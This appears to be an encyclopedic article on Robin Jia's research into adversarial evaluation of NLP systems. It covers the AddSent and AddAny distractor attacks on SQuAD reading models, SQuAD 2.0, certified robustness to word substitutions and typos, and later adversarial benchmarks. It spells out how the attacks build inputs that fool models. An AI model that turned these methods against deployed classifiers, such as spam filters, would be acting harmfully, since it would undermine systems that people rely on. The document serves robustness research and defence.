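# Robin Jia's influence on adversarial evaluation and robustness research in natural language processing

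## What did Robin Jia's adversarial test of reading systems show?

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. In 2017, he and Percy Liang, his doctoral adviser at Stanford University, published *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They tested sixteen programs that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. When they added an irrelevant sentence to the paragraphs, the programs' average score fell by more than half, but people still answered most questions correctly. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, and Jia points to it on his homepage when he writes that he has "long advocated for benchmarking robustness".

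### The benchmark and its score

A benchmark is a fixed task, with test examples and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Its builders normally collect all the examples by one procedure, give developers most of them as training data and hold back the rest for the test. Such a test is called in-distribution because its examples come from the same source as the training examples. It catches a system that has merely memorized its training data, but not one that relies on a shortcut that works on most examples collected this way.

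Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, including Liang, built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*, 2016) by paying crowdworkers to read Wikipedia paragraphs, write up to five questions on each and highlight the answers in the text. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles, which are split into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for a private test set. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to pick where the answer starts and ends.

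The main measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system answers "monsoon trough". The scorer ignores articles, so the reference has four words. Both of the system's words are in the reference, so precision is 1, but they cover only half of it, so recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2/3, or 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the one that gives the highest F1. It then averages the scores over all questions.

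The first serious baseline, a logistic regression model, scored 51.0 F1 in 2016, while people scored 86.8. By the time Jia and Liang wrote, the best system scored 84.7, close to the human figure then in use, 91.2.

Jia and Liang doubted that a high score on SQuAD showed that a system could read. They cited an argument by Weissenborn and colleagues that simple heuristics could answer many SQuAD questions by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a date or a person's name, close to words that also occur in the question. A system that had learned only this would still score well on SQuAD's own test set.

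Other researchers had already built tests on similar suspicions, and Jia and Liang cite several in their 2017 paper. Hector Levesque's Winograd Schema challenge consisted of handcrafted puzzles about what a pronoun or phrase refers to, which a system could solve only with knowledge of the world. LAMBADA, from 2016, was a difficult subset of a large text collection, chosen to test whether language models could use distant context. Build It Break It, a shared task from 2017, invited researchers to write pairs of nearly identical sentences that would fool systems for sentiment analysis and for working out who did what to whom. The phrase "adversarial evaluation" had already appeared in the title of a 2012 paper by N. A. Smith. Jia and Liang added a way to take a large existing benchmark and alter its examples automatically. That let them test systems on sentences of a kind SQuAD hardly contained,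 without collecting a new dataset. Jia later made only a narrow claim to priority, that this was the first work to fool neural reading comprehension systems with simple alterations to their inputs.

### What counts as a fair attack

Write $p$ for a paragraph, $q$ for a question, $a$ for the correct answer and $f$ for the model. Let $v$ be the F1 score that the model earns on one example. Standard accuracy is the average of $v$ over the test set. An adversary $A$ is a function that takes an example, and optionally the model too, and returns an altered example. Adversarial accuracy is then the average score on the altered examples:

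$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(p,q,a)\in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

A system's score on the altered examples is meaningful only if each example meets two conditions. It must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the stated answer correct; otherwise, a low score might only reflect a faulty test. It must also be close to the original, or the adversary could substitute an unrelated and much harder question. Jia and Liang did not formally define "close", but in practice they met the condition by leaving the question, the answer and the whole original paragraph unchanged.

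The standard way to meet both conditions in computer vision was to add noise too faint for a person to see. The noise could not change what an image showed, but it often changed what a model predicted. Such a model is oversensitive, meaning that it reacts to an edit that preserves meaning. The obvious equivalent for text is paraphrasing, but software could not paraphrase reliably in 2017 because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

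Jia and Liang used this difficulty to look for the opposite fault. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" look similar but report different events. A model that treats the second sentence as an answer to a question about Tesla is overstable, meaning that its interpretation stays the same when an edit changes the meaning. The attack therefore adds a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question without answering it. In the paper's opening example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end, a leading model answered "Jeff Dean".

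### How the adversaries build their sentences

The main adversary, AddSent, has four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate them with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with near neighbours in a space of word vectors, where words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program returns the original example.
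2. Choose a fake answer of the same type. Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and picked one fake answer for each by hand. Here the software tags the true answer as a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement. About 50 handwritten rules turn questions into declarative sentences, and the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
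4. Repair and check the sentence. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar independently, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model, up to five per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The new sentence goes at the end of the paragraph because putting it at the beginning would displace the topic sentence, and putting it in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

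AddOneSent follows the same procedure but replaces the last selection with a random choice of one approved sentence. It never queries the model, so every model is tested with the same distractor.

AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it tries twenty more common words and every word of the question, then keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected F1 score, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The output is gibberish full of words from the question. A variant, AddCommon, uses only common words. Both need far more access to the model than AddSent does, since they require thousands of queries per example and the model's output probabilities.

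### The scores

Jia and Liang ran the tests on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They had designed the adversaries while working with four systems, which were single models and ensembles of several models for two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They then tested AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. The AddOneSent averages in the table below are calculated from the paper's scores for each model.

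| Test | Sixteen models, mean F1 | Four development models, mean F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.4 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 46.6 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 36.4 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | not run | 46.1 | not run |
| AddAny | not run | 6.7 | not run |

Most of the 13.1-point human drop under AddSent is an effect of the scoring, so it is less of a threat to the test's validity than it looks. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people make careless mistakes at random. If a group of readers slips on 5% of questions, the chance of at least one slip in five tries is about 23%. AddOneSent gives people a single version, and they lose only 3.4 points. This test allows a fairer comparison with the sixteen models, which lose almost 29 points on it on average. The headline figure of 36.4 therefore somewhat overstates the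 contrast with people, but the contrast is still very large.

When one of the four main models answered incorrectly under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people who answered incorrectly. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one added sentence that could pass for a real answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven other added sentences had small grammatical errors.

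More surprisingly, the models' ordinary scores did little to predict their scores under attack. The BiDAF ensemble beat the single BiDAF model by 4.5 points on the original paragraphs, but under AddSent the two scored almost the same (34.2 against 34.3). The Dynamic Chunk Reader was second from last on the original questions, with 69.3, but its 37.8 under attack was higher than the BiDAF ensemble's score. Two versions of the Mnemonic Reader scored highest under attack, with just over 46. Jia and Liang guessed that a component linking distant parts of the paragraph helped the Mnemonic Reader gather evidence for the right answer, though they did not test this.

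When the BiDAF ensemble withstood the attack, the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it failed. The questions it still answered correctly also tended to be shorter, and changing one word in a short question leaves the distractor with little in common with it. Both patterns would be expected if word matching produced many of the right answers as well as wrong ones.

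The paper's most dramatic number, AddAny's 6.7, is probably its least informative, because much of the damage was specific to the model under attack. Word sequences that AddAny had tuned against the single Match-LSTM model cut that model's score to 7.6, but the other three models still scored between 54 and 61 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred far better. Those selected against the same Match-LSTM model cut the BiDAF ensemble's score to 39.1, below its 46.9 with a random distractor. The evidence for a weakness common to the whole generation of systems comes from AddSent and AddOneSent.

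### Training on distractors

Jia and Liang also tested whether training on distractors would help a model resist them. They ran the first three steps of AddSent on the training set, skipping the fourth because crowdsourcing it would have cost too much. They then added the raw sentences to the ordinary data and retrained BiDAF from scratch. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its F1 on the original paragraphs fell by less than a point.

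Then they made two small changes to the test, putting the distractor at the start of the paragraph and using a new set of fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". On this version, AddSentMod, the retrained model scored 39.2, and the model trained without distractors scored 34.3. The most likely explanation, which they give, is that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of fake answers.

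To address this problem, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, placed the training distractors at random positions and drew each fake answer from real answers of the same type elsewhere in SQuAD. With a stronger version of BiDAF, training on plain AddSent examples gave 46.85 F1 on AddSentMod, and training on the varied examples gave 77.06, while the score on ordinary SQuAD fell by about one point. Varying the position mattered more than varying the fake answers. A model trained with distractors only at the end scored 79.54 when the test put them at the end and 51.96 when it put them at the start, whereas using a fixed list of fake answers lowered the score by only about three points.

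So the network could learn to reject these distractors once the training data ruled out easier strategies. This suggests that SQuAD was partly to blame for the models' failures. Jia's doctoral dissertation, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), similarly traces part of the problem to SQuAD's guarantee that every paragraph contains an answer. Under that guarantee, a system can choose the span most closely related to the question without checking whether it is an answer. SQuAD 2.0, which Jia helped build, removed the guarantee by adding unanswerable questions.

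All of Wang and Bansal's test sets insert one sentence made from an altered question, so their score of 77.06 is evidence of robustness to that kind of distractor and little else. A recent paper, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), has the same limitation. It tested ELECTRA-base, a very small model by current standards, and measured exact matches instead of F1. The model scored 85.46 on SQuAD and 68.90 on AddSent. After further training on a mix with 20% AddSent examples, it scored 89.97 and 88.43. This nearly closed the gap, but the test used the same kind of distractor as the training. The 2017 experiment also looked successful under that condition.

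Better models made partial progress without any such training. Jia reports AddSent results for five systems that appeared after the 2017 paper. The weakest, SAN, scored 84.4 on the original questions and 46.6 under AddSent. The strongest, an ensemble of BERT, scored 91.5 and 61.1. BERT is a network first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The ensemble led SAN by 7 points on the original questions and by more than 14 under AddSent, so general improvement did carry over to distractors. BERT came within about a point of people on the original paragraphs, but it trailed them by more than 18 points under both AddSent and AddOneSent.

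### Why worst cases should count

A sceptic can accept these numbers and still doubt that they matter. Wikipedia articles rarely contain distracting sentences like the one about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl. If a system correctly answers nine in ten real questions, its failures on sentences written to confuse it may seem unimportant.

In his dissertation, Jia distinguishes a dataset from a task. SQuAD samples one narrow kind of question about one kind of text, while the task of question answering covers any passage and any question that a competent reader could handle. CNN made a claim about the broader task in January 2018, when it told its readers that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Benchmark scores support conclusions about the task only if training and test data come from roughly the same source, which Jia calls the in-distribution assumption. He defines robustness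 as the ability to perform well when that assumption fails, which can happen without any adversary. Jia cites an experiment by Yogatama and colleagues in which a BERT model trained on SQuAD scored 86.5 F1 there but 35.6 on TriviaQA, a dataset in the same format whose questions come from trivia competitions.

Jia then considers the worst case. To have solved the task, a system must give reasonable answers to every paragraph and question that people find easy, which means no adversary can find one that defeats it. Jia finds this idea in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. The interrogator wants to expose the machine, so the machine must be ready for any question. Jia uses the adversary to make the questions hard and varied enough, since a clever opponent will find a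 serious flaw that a random sample could miss. He does not conclude that understanding language is a contest. He distinguishes Turing's original game from the looser modern "Turing test", in which a judge guesses whether a finished text came from a machine. Passing that version proves much less, because nobody is probing for weaknesses.

The argument is a convincing account of what "solved" should mean, but a weaker guide to which failures deserve attention, because it treats every easy question as equally important, however unlikely anyone is to ask it. Taken literally, it also sets a standard that people miss, as their 3.4-point loss under AddOneSent suggests. Jia grants that an unrestricted interrogator sets an unrealistic standard for current models and offers no practical guidance. He therefore restricts the adversary to one kind of change at a time, as AddSent does. Failing AddSent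 is clear evidence about one skill, telling a relevant sentence from a similar irrelevant one, but it doesn't show how often lacking that skill would hurt an actual user.

The restriction also creates a difficulty. Jia writes that it is unclear how to turn the distractor examples into a "meaningful, clearly-defined challenge for system developers". Developers who know how the test makes its distractors can add similar ones to the training data and score well, as the retrained BiDAF did, without solving the larger problem. Developers who do not know can do little except try to improve accuracy on SQuAD in general, because there are a huge number of possible distracting sentences. Jia contrasts this with synonym swaps and typos, where developers can know exactly which changes the adversary may make but still cannot train on all of them, because the changes combine into too many versions of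 each sentence.

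## Did harder data and mathematical guarantees make models robust?

From 2018 to 2020, Jia and his co-authors tried to fix such failures by collecting examples that models could not solve with familiar shortcuts, and by training models that provably keep the right answer under every edit on a fixed list. Neither method made models robust in general. Models soon reached high accuracy on the new data. The proofs cover only the listed edits, and this training lowered accuracy on ordinary text.

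### Questions that the text does not answer

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not, to remove the shortcut that SQuAD's guaranteed answers had created. They released the combined dataset as SQuAD 2.0.

Crowdworkers wrote the new questions, spending about seven minutes on each paragraph. Each worker saw a whole Wikipedia article, with the existing SQuAD questions as examples, and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that were impossible to answer from that paragraph alone.

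Two rules kept these unanswerable questions from being easy to spot. Each question had to mention people or things from the paragraph, so that a system couldn't reject it just for sharing few words with the text. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for. If the paragraph names no company, for example, a system can reject a question about which company began in 1992 for that reason alone. One paragraph in the dataset mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", to which the Bald Eagle Protection Act is the plausible wrong answer.

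A system could now abstain from answering. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned full marks and any answer earned zero. Answerable questions were still scored by F1, so abstaining earned nothing. Each model estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when the estimate passed a threshold that Rajpurkar and colleagues had tuned on the development set.

The best of the three models scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, while people scored 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, the percentage of test questions with no answer, so the best model was closer to that program than to people. On the original SQuAD, the same kind of model had scored 85.8, only 5.4 points behind people. That gap was probably too small, because the human score came from a single person, while the new one came from a majority vote over about five answers per question. But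 this change can hardly explain why the gap grew to 23.2 points.

Having people write the unanswerable questions made the task much harder. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also trained and tested the models on unanswerable questions made with AddSent's automatic word swaps. The best model scored 89.6 on that version and 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0's development set. They concluded that their questions were difficult even for models trained on similar ones, which had not been true of the AddSent distractors.

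That advantage was gone by 2020, when Jia wrote that leading models did very well on SQuAD 2.0 and had little room left to improve. He thought the team had been "too influenced by the intuition of adversarial distractors" and had sacrificed diversity and naturalness for difficulty. Real users might never ask such questions, and the questions were no longer very hard once models could train on tens of thousands of them. The team's 2018 inspection supports the point about diversity, since 41 of the 100 unanswerable questions they examined relied on an antonym or on a swapped name, number or date, the same kinds of change that AddSent makes.

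Jia suggested collecting questions from people who cannot see the passage, and so cannot write questions designed to fool a model. Most of the resulting mismatches between question and passage would be easy to reject, but a realistic setting would contain a huge number of them. A search engine has to reject almost every page on the web, so even a tiny error rate fills its results with wrong pages. Jia tested this on finding duplicate questions on Quora, with duplicates as rare as they are in practice. He measured average precision, which is how well a system ranks true matches above false ones. Leading models trained on the standard dataset, which contains a far larger share of duplicates, reached 2.4%. Training instead on pairs selected for labeling because the model was least certain about them raised this to 32.5%, a large gain from better data but still a poor result.

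Training on SQuAD 2.0 also taught models a narrower kind of caution than the title *Know What You Don't Know* suggests, because a model can still answer wrongly when the text contains a clear answer, especially if the question is of an unfamiliar kind. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether a model could abstain in these cases in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on the original SQuAD, tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, and measured how many questions it could answer while staying 80% accurate.

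When BERT abstained according to its own probabilities, it answered 48.2% of the questions. Those probabilities were a poor guide because the same value corresponded to different accuracy on different data. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues trained a small second model to predict BERT's mistakes, using examples from SQuAD and from a third dataset that was not in the test. This raised the share of questions answered to 56.1%, while a perfect predictor would have reached 74.9%. Training BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to the original, made almost no difference. Recognizing that a text contains no answer therefore seems to be a separate skill from recognizing that one's own answer is unreliable.

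### Bounding every version of a sentence at once

Extra training examples help even less when small edits can be combined. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who may replace any number of words in a text with similar ones. If a film review has 100 replaceable words and each has one alternative, the review has $2^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{30}$. Among the IMDB reviews they used, the median had $10^{31}$ versions and the largest number was $10^{271}$. Nobody can run a model on all of them, and a search that finds no harmful version may have missed one.

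Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, a technique from computer vision. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in a network, from the words through each layer to the output. If every output within the limits gives the correct label, the model labels every version of the text correctly.

A network represents each word $w$ as a vector $\phi(w)$, a list of numbers. Let $S(x,i)$ be the set of words allowed at position $i$ of the text $x$, including the original word. For each coordinate $j$ of the vector, the limits are the smallest and largest values among the allowed words:

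$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

Next comes a linear layer, in which each unit computes a weighted sum $h = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_mx_m + b$. Each input $x_k$ lies somewhere between $\ell_k$ and $u_k$. If the weight $a_k$ is positive, the term $a_kx_k$ is largest when $x_k = u_k$. If the weight is negative, the term is largest when $x_k = \ell_k$. Adding up the largest terms gives the upper limit, and adding up the smallest gives the lower one:

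$$u_h = \sum_{a_k>0} a_k u_k + \sum_{a_k<0} a_k \ell_k + b, \qquad \ell_h = \sum_{a_k>0} a_k \ell_k + \sum_{a_k<0} a_k u_k + b$$

The network then applies an activation function $\sigma$ to $h$. Many such functions are monotone, meaning that the output never falls as the input rises, and for these the new range is $[\sigma(\ell_h), \sigma(u_h)]$. Rules for these two operations already existed. Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and for softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, to handle the recurrent and attention layers common in language models.

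In an invented example, a review has two words, each represented by a single number. The first word and its substitutes have values in $[0.4, 0.9]$, and the second and its substitutes have values in $[0, 0.1]$. The model adds the two numbers and a bias of $-0.2$, and it labels the review positive if the result is above zero. The lowest possible score is $0.4 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.2$ and the highest is $0.9 + 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Every combination of substitutes therefore gives a positive score, so these two sums are enough to certify the positive label.

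The limits can also be too wide, because the method does not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose that $x$ lies in $[0.4, 0.9]$, that one unit of the network holds $x$ and another holds $0.5x$, and that the next layer subtracts the second from the first to get the score. The method treats the two units as independent, so it combines the smallest $x$ with the largest $0.5x$ to get $0.4 - 0.45 = -0.05$, and the largest $x$ with the smallest $0.5x$ to get $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Since $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, the true range is actually $[0.2, 0.45]$. The score is always positive, but the certificate fails because the computed range $[-0.05, 0.7]$ includes negative numbers. Such errors never produce a false certificate, but they make the method miss true ones, and they tend to grow with each layer.

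Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to have tight limits. For a training example $z$ and network weights $\theta$, let $f(z,\theta)$ be the ordinary loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is, and let $u^{\text{final}}(z,\theta)$ be the computed upper limit on the loss over all allowed substitutions. Training minimizes a mixture of the two:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{z \in D} \Big[(1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(z,\theta)\Big]$$

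The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the worst case. Training began with artificially narrow input ranges and widened them gradually. The network also learned to transform the word vectors so that similar words fit into a smaller box. Without this step, no convolutional network (a type that scans short runs of words) could be certified as robust on more than 52.2% of the development reviews.

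### What the guarantee bought

The table gives accuracy on IMDB reviews for a convolutional network, and on SNLI for a simpler model that adds up word vectors. In SNLI, the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker could change only the second sentence. "Attacked" is accuracy against a search for word substitutions that make the model answer wrongly. "Certified" is the share of examples on which interval bounds prove that no allowed substitution can do so.

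| Training method | IMDB attacked, % | IMDB certified, % | SNLI attacked, % | SNLI certified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Extra examples with random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified training | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the attacked and certified figures, which differ by less than a percentage point for the IMDB model with certified training. The abstract of Jia's dissertation rounds up the starting figure, giving the improvement as "from 10% to 75%". On SNLI's much shorter sentences, training on random extra examples achieved most of the same gain under attack, but without a proof. The case for certified training is therefore strongest on long texts, which have the most combinations of word substitutions.

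This robustness came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered text, from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on who writes the input. A spam filter faces people who will keep rewording a message until it gets through, but a company that sorts ordinary film reviews would lose eight points of accuracy to guard against an attack that may never happen.

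The guarantee covers any number of word replacements, but each must come from a list of at most eight close neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. It does not cover adding, deleting or reordering words, so it offers no protection against AddSent. It addresses oversensitivity, while AddSent exposes overstability. Reducing oversensitivity can even make overstability worse. If a list includes a word that changes the meaning, certified training teaches the model to ignore a difference that should affect its prediction.

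Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) developed the same approach in parallel. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, they allowed only a limited number of changes per text, such as three. The changes were either synonyms or letters mistyped as a neighbour on the keyboard. This limit also let them check every combination by brute force, and the results were the best evidence that a proof is worth having. A model trained on harmful typos found by an attack program scored 74.9% against that program, but it withstood every combination of up to three typos on only 25.8% of sentences. A model trained with interval bounds scored 73.1% on the same brute-force check. Its accuracy on clean text was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training. With synonyms, which allow far fewer combinations, the two methods were almost level, at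 74.6% and 76.5%.

### Why BERT needed a different method

All these certified models were small, and by 2019 they were well behind BERT in ordinary accuracy. Jia gives three reasons why interval bounds did not work on BERT:

- BERT's activation function is not monotone, so the simple rule for activations does not apply and the available limits are loose.
- BERT splits rare words into pieces. Replacing a word can therefore change the length of the input, which the method cannot handle.
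- BERT has many more layers, and the limits widen with depth.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, avoided the problem by handling typos before the text reached the network. The attacker may make one typo in every word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules. Their system first replaces each word with a code shared by words it could be mistaken for, and an ordinary BERT model then learns the task from the coded text. If every typo of a word leads to the same code, BERT receives identical input and must give an identical answer, whatever its size or design.

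The difficulty is choosing which words should share a code. "Aet" could be a typo for "at" or "abet", so giving these two words the same code removes the ambiguity. But "abet" also shares a typo with "about", and merging every such pair would group words that nobody would confuse. In 2019, Jia and colleagues had considered merging synonyms and found that one group would contain 19,122 of 50,000 words, including both "good" and "bad".

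Jones and colleagues therefore balanced two goals when they sorted words into clusters $C$:

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is how often word $w_i$ occurs and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of different codes that its typos can produce. Stability is high when common words have few possible codes. In the formula for fidelity, $v_i$ is a vector that stands for the word alone and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the frequency-weighted average for its cluster. Fidelity is low when several common words share a cluster, because the model can no longer tell them apart. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most improves $\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$, stopping when no merge improves it. The main experiments use $\gamma = 0.3$.

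Most sentences then have only a few possible coded versions, so the team could run BERT on all of them and calculate the worst case exactly. Across six classification datasets, a limited search for harmful typos cut ordinary BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 6.6%. With the codes, BERT scored 71.3% against every permitted combination of typos. If anything, this gap understates the benefit of the codes, because a full search would probably have found more of ordinary BERT's errors. Running a spelling corrector before BERT raised accuracy to only 35.3% against the limited search.

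The codes reduced average accuracy on clean text to 76.1%, a loss of about ten points. Even so, combining this simple defence with a stronger model worked well. On sentences from film reviews, BERT with the codes scored 80.7% in the worst case, higher than the DeepMind group's typo-resistant model scored on clean text. The same codes also worked for all six tasks, whereas certified training must be repeated for each task. But the guarantee covers only the listed kinds of typos, not synonyms or added sentences.

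### Smoothing, and the limits for large language models

Randomized smoothing offered a way to certify deep networks without tracking limits through every layer. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and averages the results. A small shift in the input barely changes the average, so a label that wins by a wide margin must also win for all nearby inputs. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average probabilities of the top two labels are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label is safe within a distance

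$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, $R$ is about 1.28.

Small amounts of noise cannot be added directly to words, so Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, combined smoothing with the interval bounds that Jia and colleagues used in 2019. A shallow encoder turns the text into a vector, and the interval bounds limit how far any permitted substitution can move that vector. A deep network then classifies noisy copies of the vector. If the substitutions cannot move it further than the certified radius $R$, they cannot change the prediction. The interval bounds stay fairly tight because they pass through only a few layers.

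Zhao and colleagues certified 76.5% of IMDB examples against word substitutions, 7.2 points more than the next-best method they compared. Their later method uses Jia's work as a component. Its certificate is a slightly weaker kind of guarantee than an interval proof because the system estimates the averages from random samples, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Each prediction also requires many runs of the network. The guarantee again covers substitutions from a fixed list. In experiments, the system also resisted some attacks that changed sentence structure, but there was no proof that it would.

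All of these guarantees apply to classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A large language model usually writes free text, so a proof about its behaviour would need an exact definition of an acceptable answer as well as a list of harmless edits to the prompt. In 2019, Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful results even for machine translation, where far fewer outputs are acceptable than in open conversation. The methods are easier to apply when a language model is used as a classifier, for instance to label spam. Robust encodings could in principle go in front of any such model, if it can still do the task from coded text. The certificate would then cover typos, but not a reworded message or a misleading sentence added to it.

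## How did later benchmarks use the idea, and is it fair to select questions that models fail?

Most researchers who built later benchmarks cited Jia and Liang's 2017 attack as evidence that high scores can mislead, but took their methods from elsewhere. Jia's firmest link to this work is Dynabench, which he co-authored, a platform where people try to write test questions that live models get wrong. Several of these benchmarks keep only the examples that some model gets wrong. This helps researchers find weaknesses, but it is a poor way to rank models, especially if one of them helped select the questions.

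### Small edits by experts

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to examples from existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. They call the resulting group of similar examples a contrast set. In the NLVR2 dataset, for instance, a model must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One true sentence describes two chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false.

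Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and most examples took one to three minutes to write. Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. The table shows results for four of the ten datasets, as F1 for DROP and as percentages correct for the others.

| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency, % |
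|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (opinions in film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 (sentences about photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a paragraph) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing (which word a phrase belongs to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy, because every extra example is another chance for an error. An NLVR2 set has about two edited examples, so a model with these accuracies and unrelated errors would be consistent on about 27% of sets, close to the actual 30.1%. The parsing result is more revealing. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last phrase belongs to "demanded", but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" it belongs to "talks". With unrelated errors, the parser would have got both versions right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. It tended to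 attach the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase was, which Jia calls overstability.

People scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples in the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them, so the edits did not simply make the task harder for everyone.

Gardner and colleagues cite the 2017 attack as evidence that accurate models fail on simple changes to their input. But they call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit doesn't change the correct answer. They also kept models out of the writing process so that the edits would not reflect one model's quirks. This contrast is slightly overstated for AddSent, which changes a few words of a question and tests whether the model detects the difference. The resemblance is not evidence that Gardner and colleagues borrowed their idea, which they trace to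 minimal pairs in linguistics and earlier tests such as the Winograd Schema challenge.

### Writing against a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while testing them against a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method for natural language inference (NLI), the task in SNLI, which is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Each crowdworker received a passage and a target label, then wrote statements until the model chose the wrong label or they ran out of tries. Other workers then checked the label. The development and test sets contain only checked examples that had fooled the model.

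In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it.

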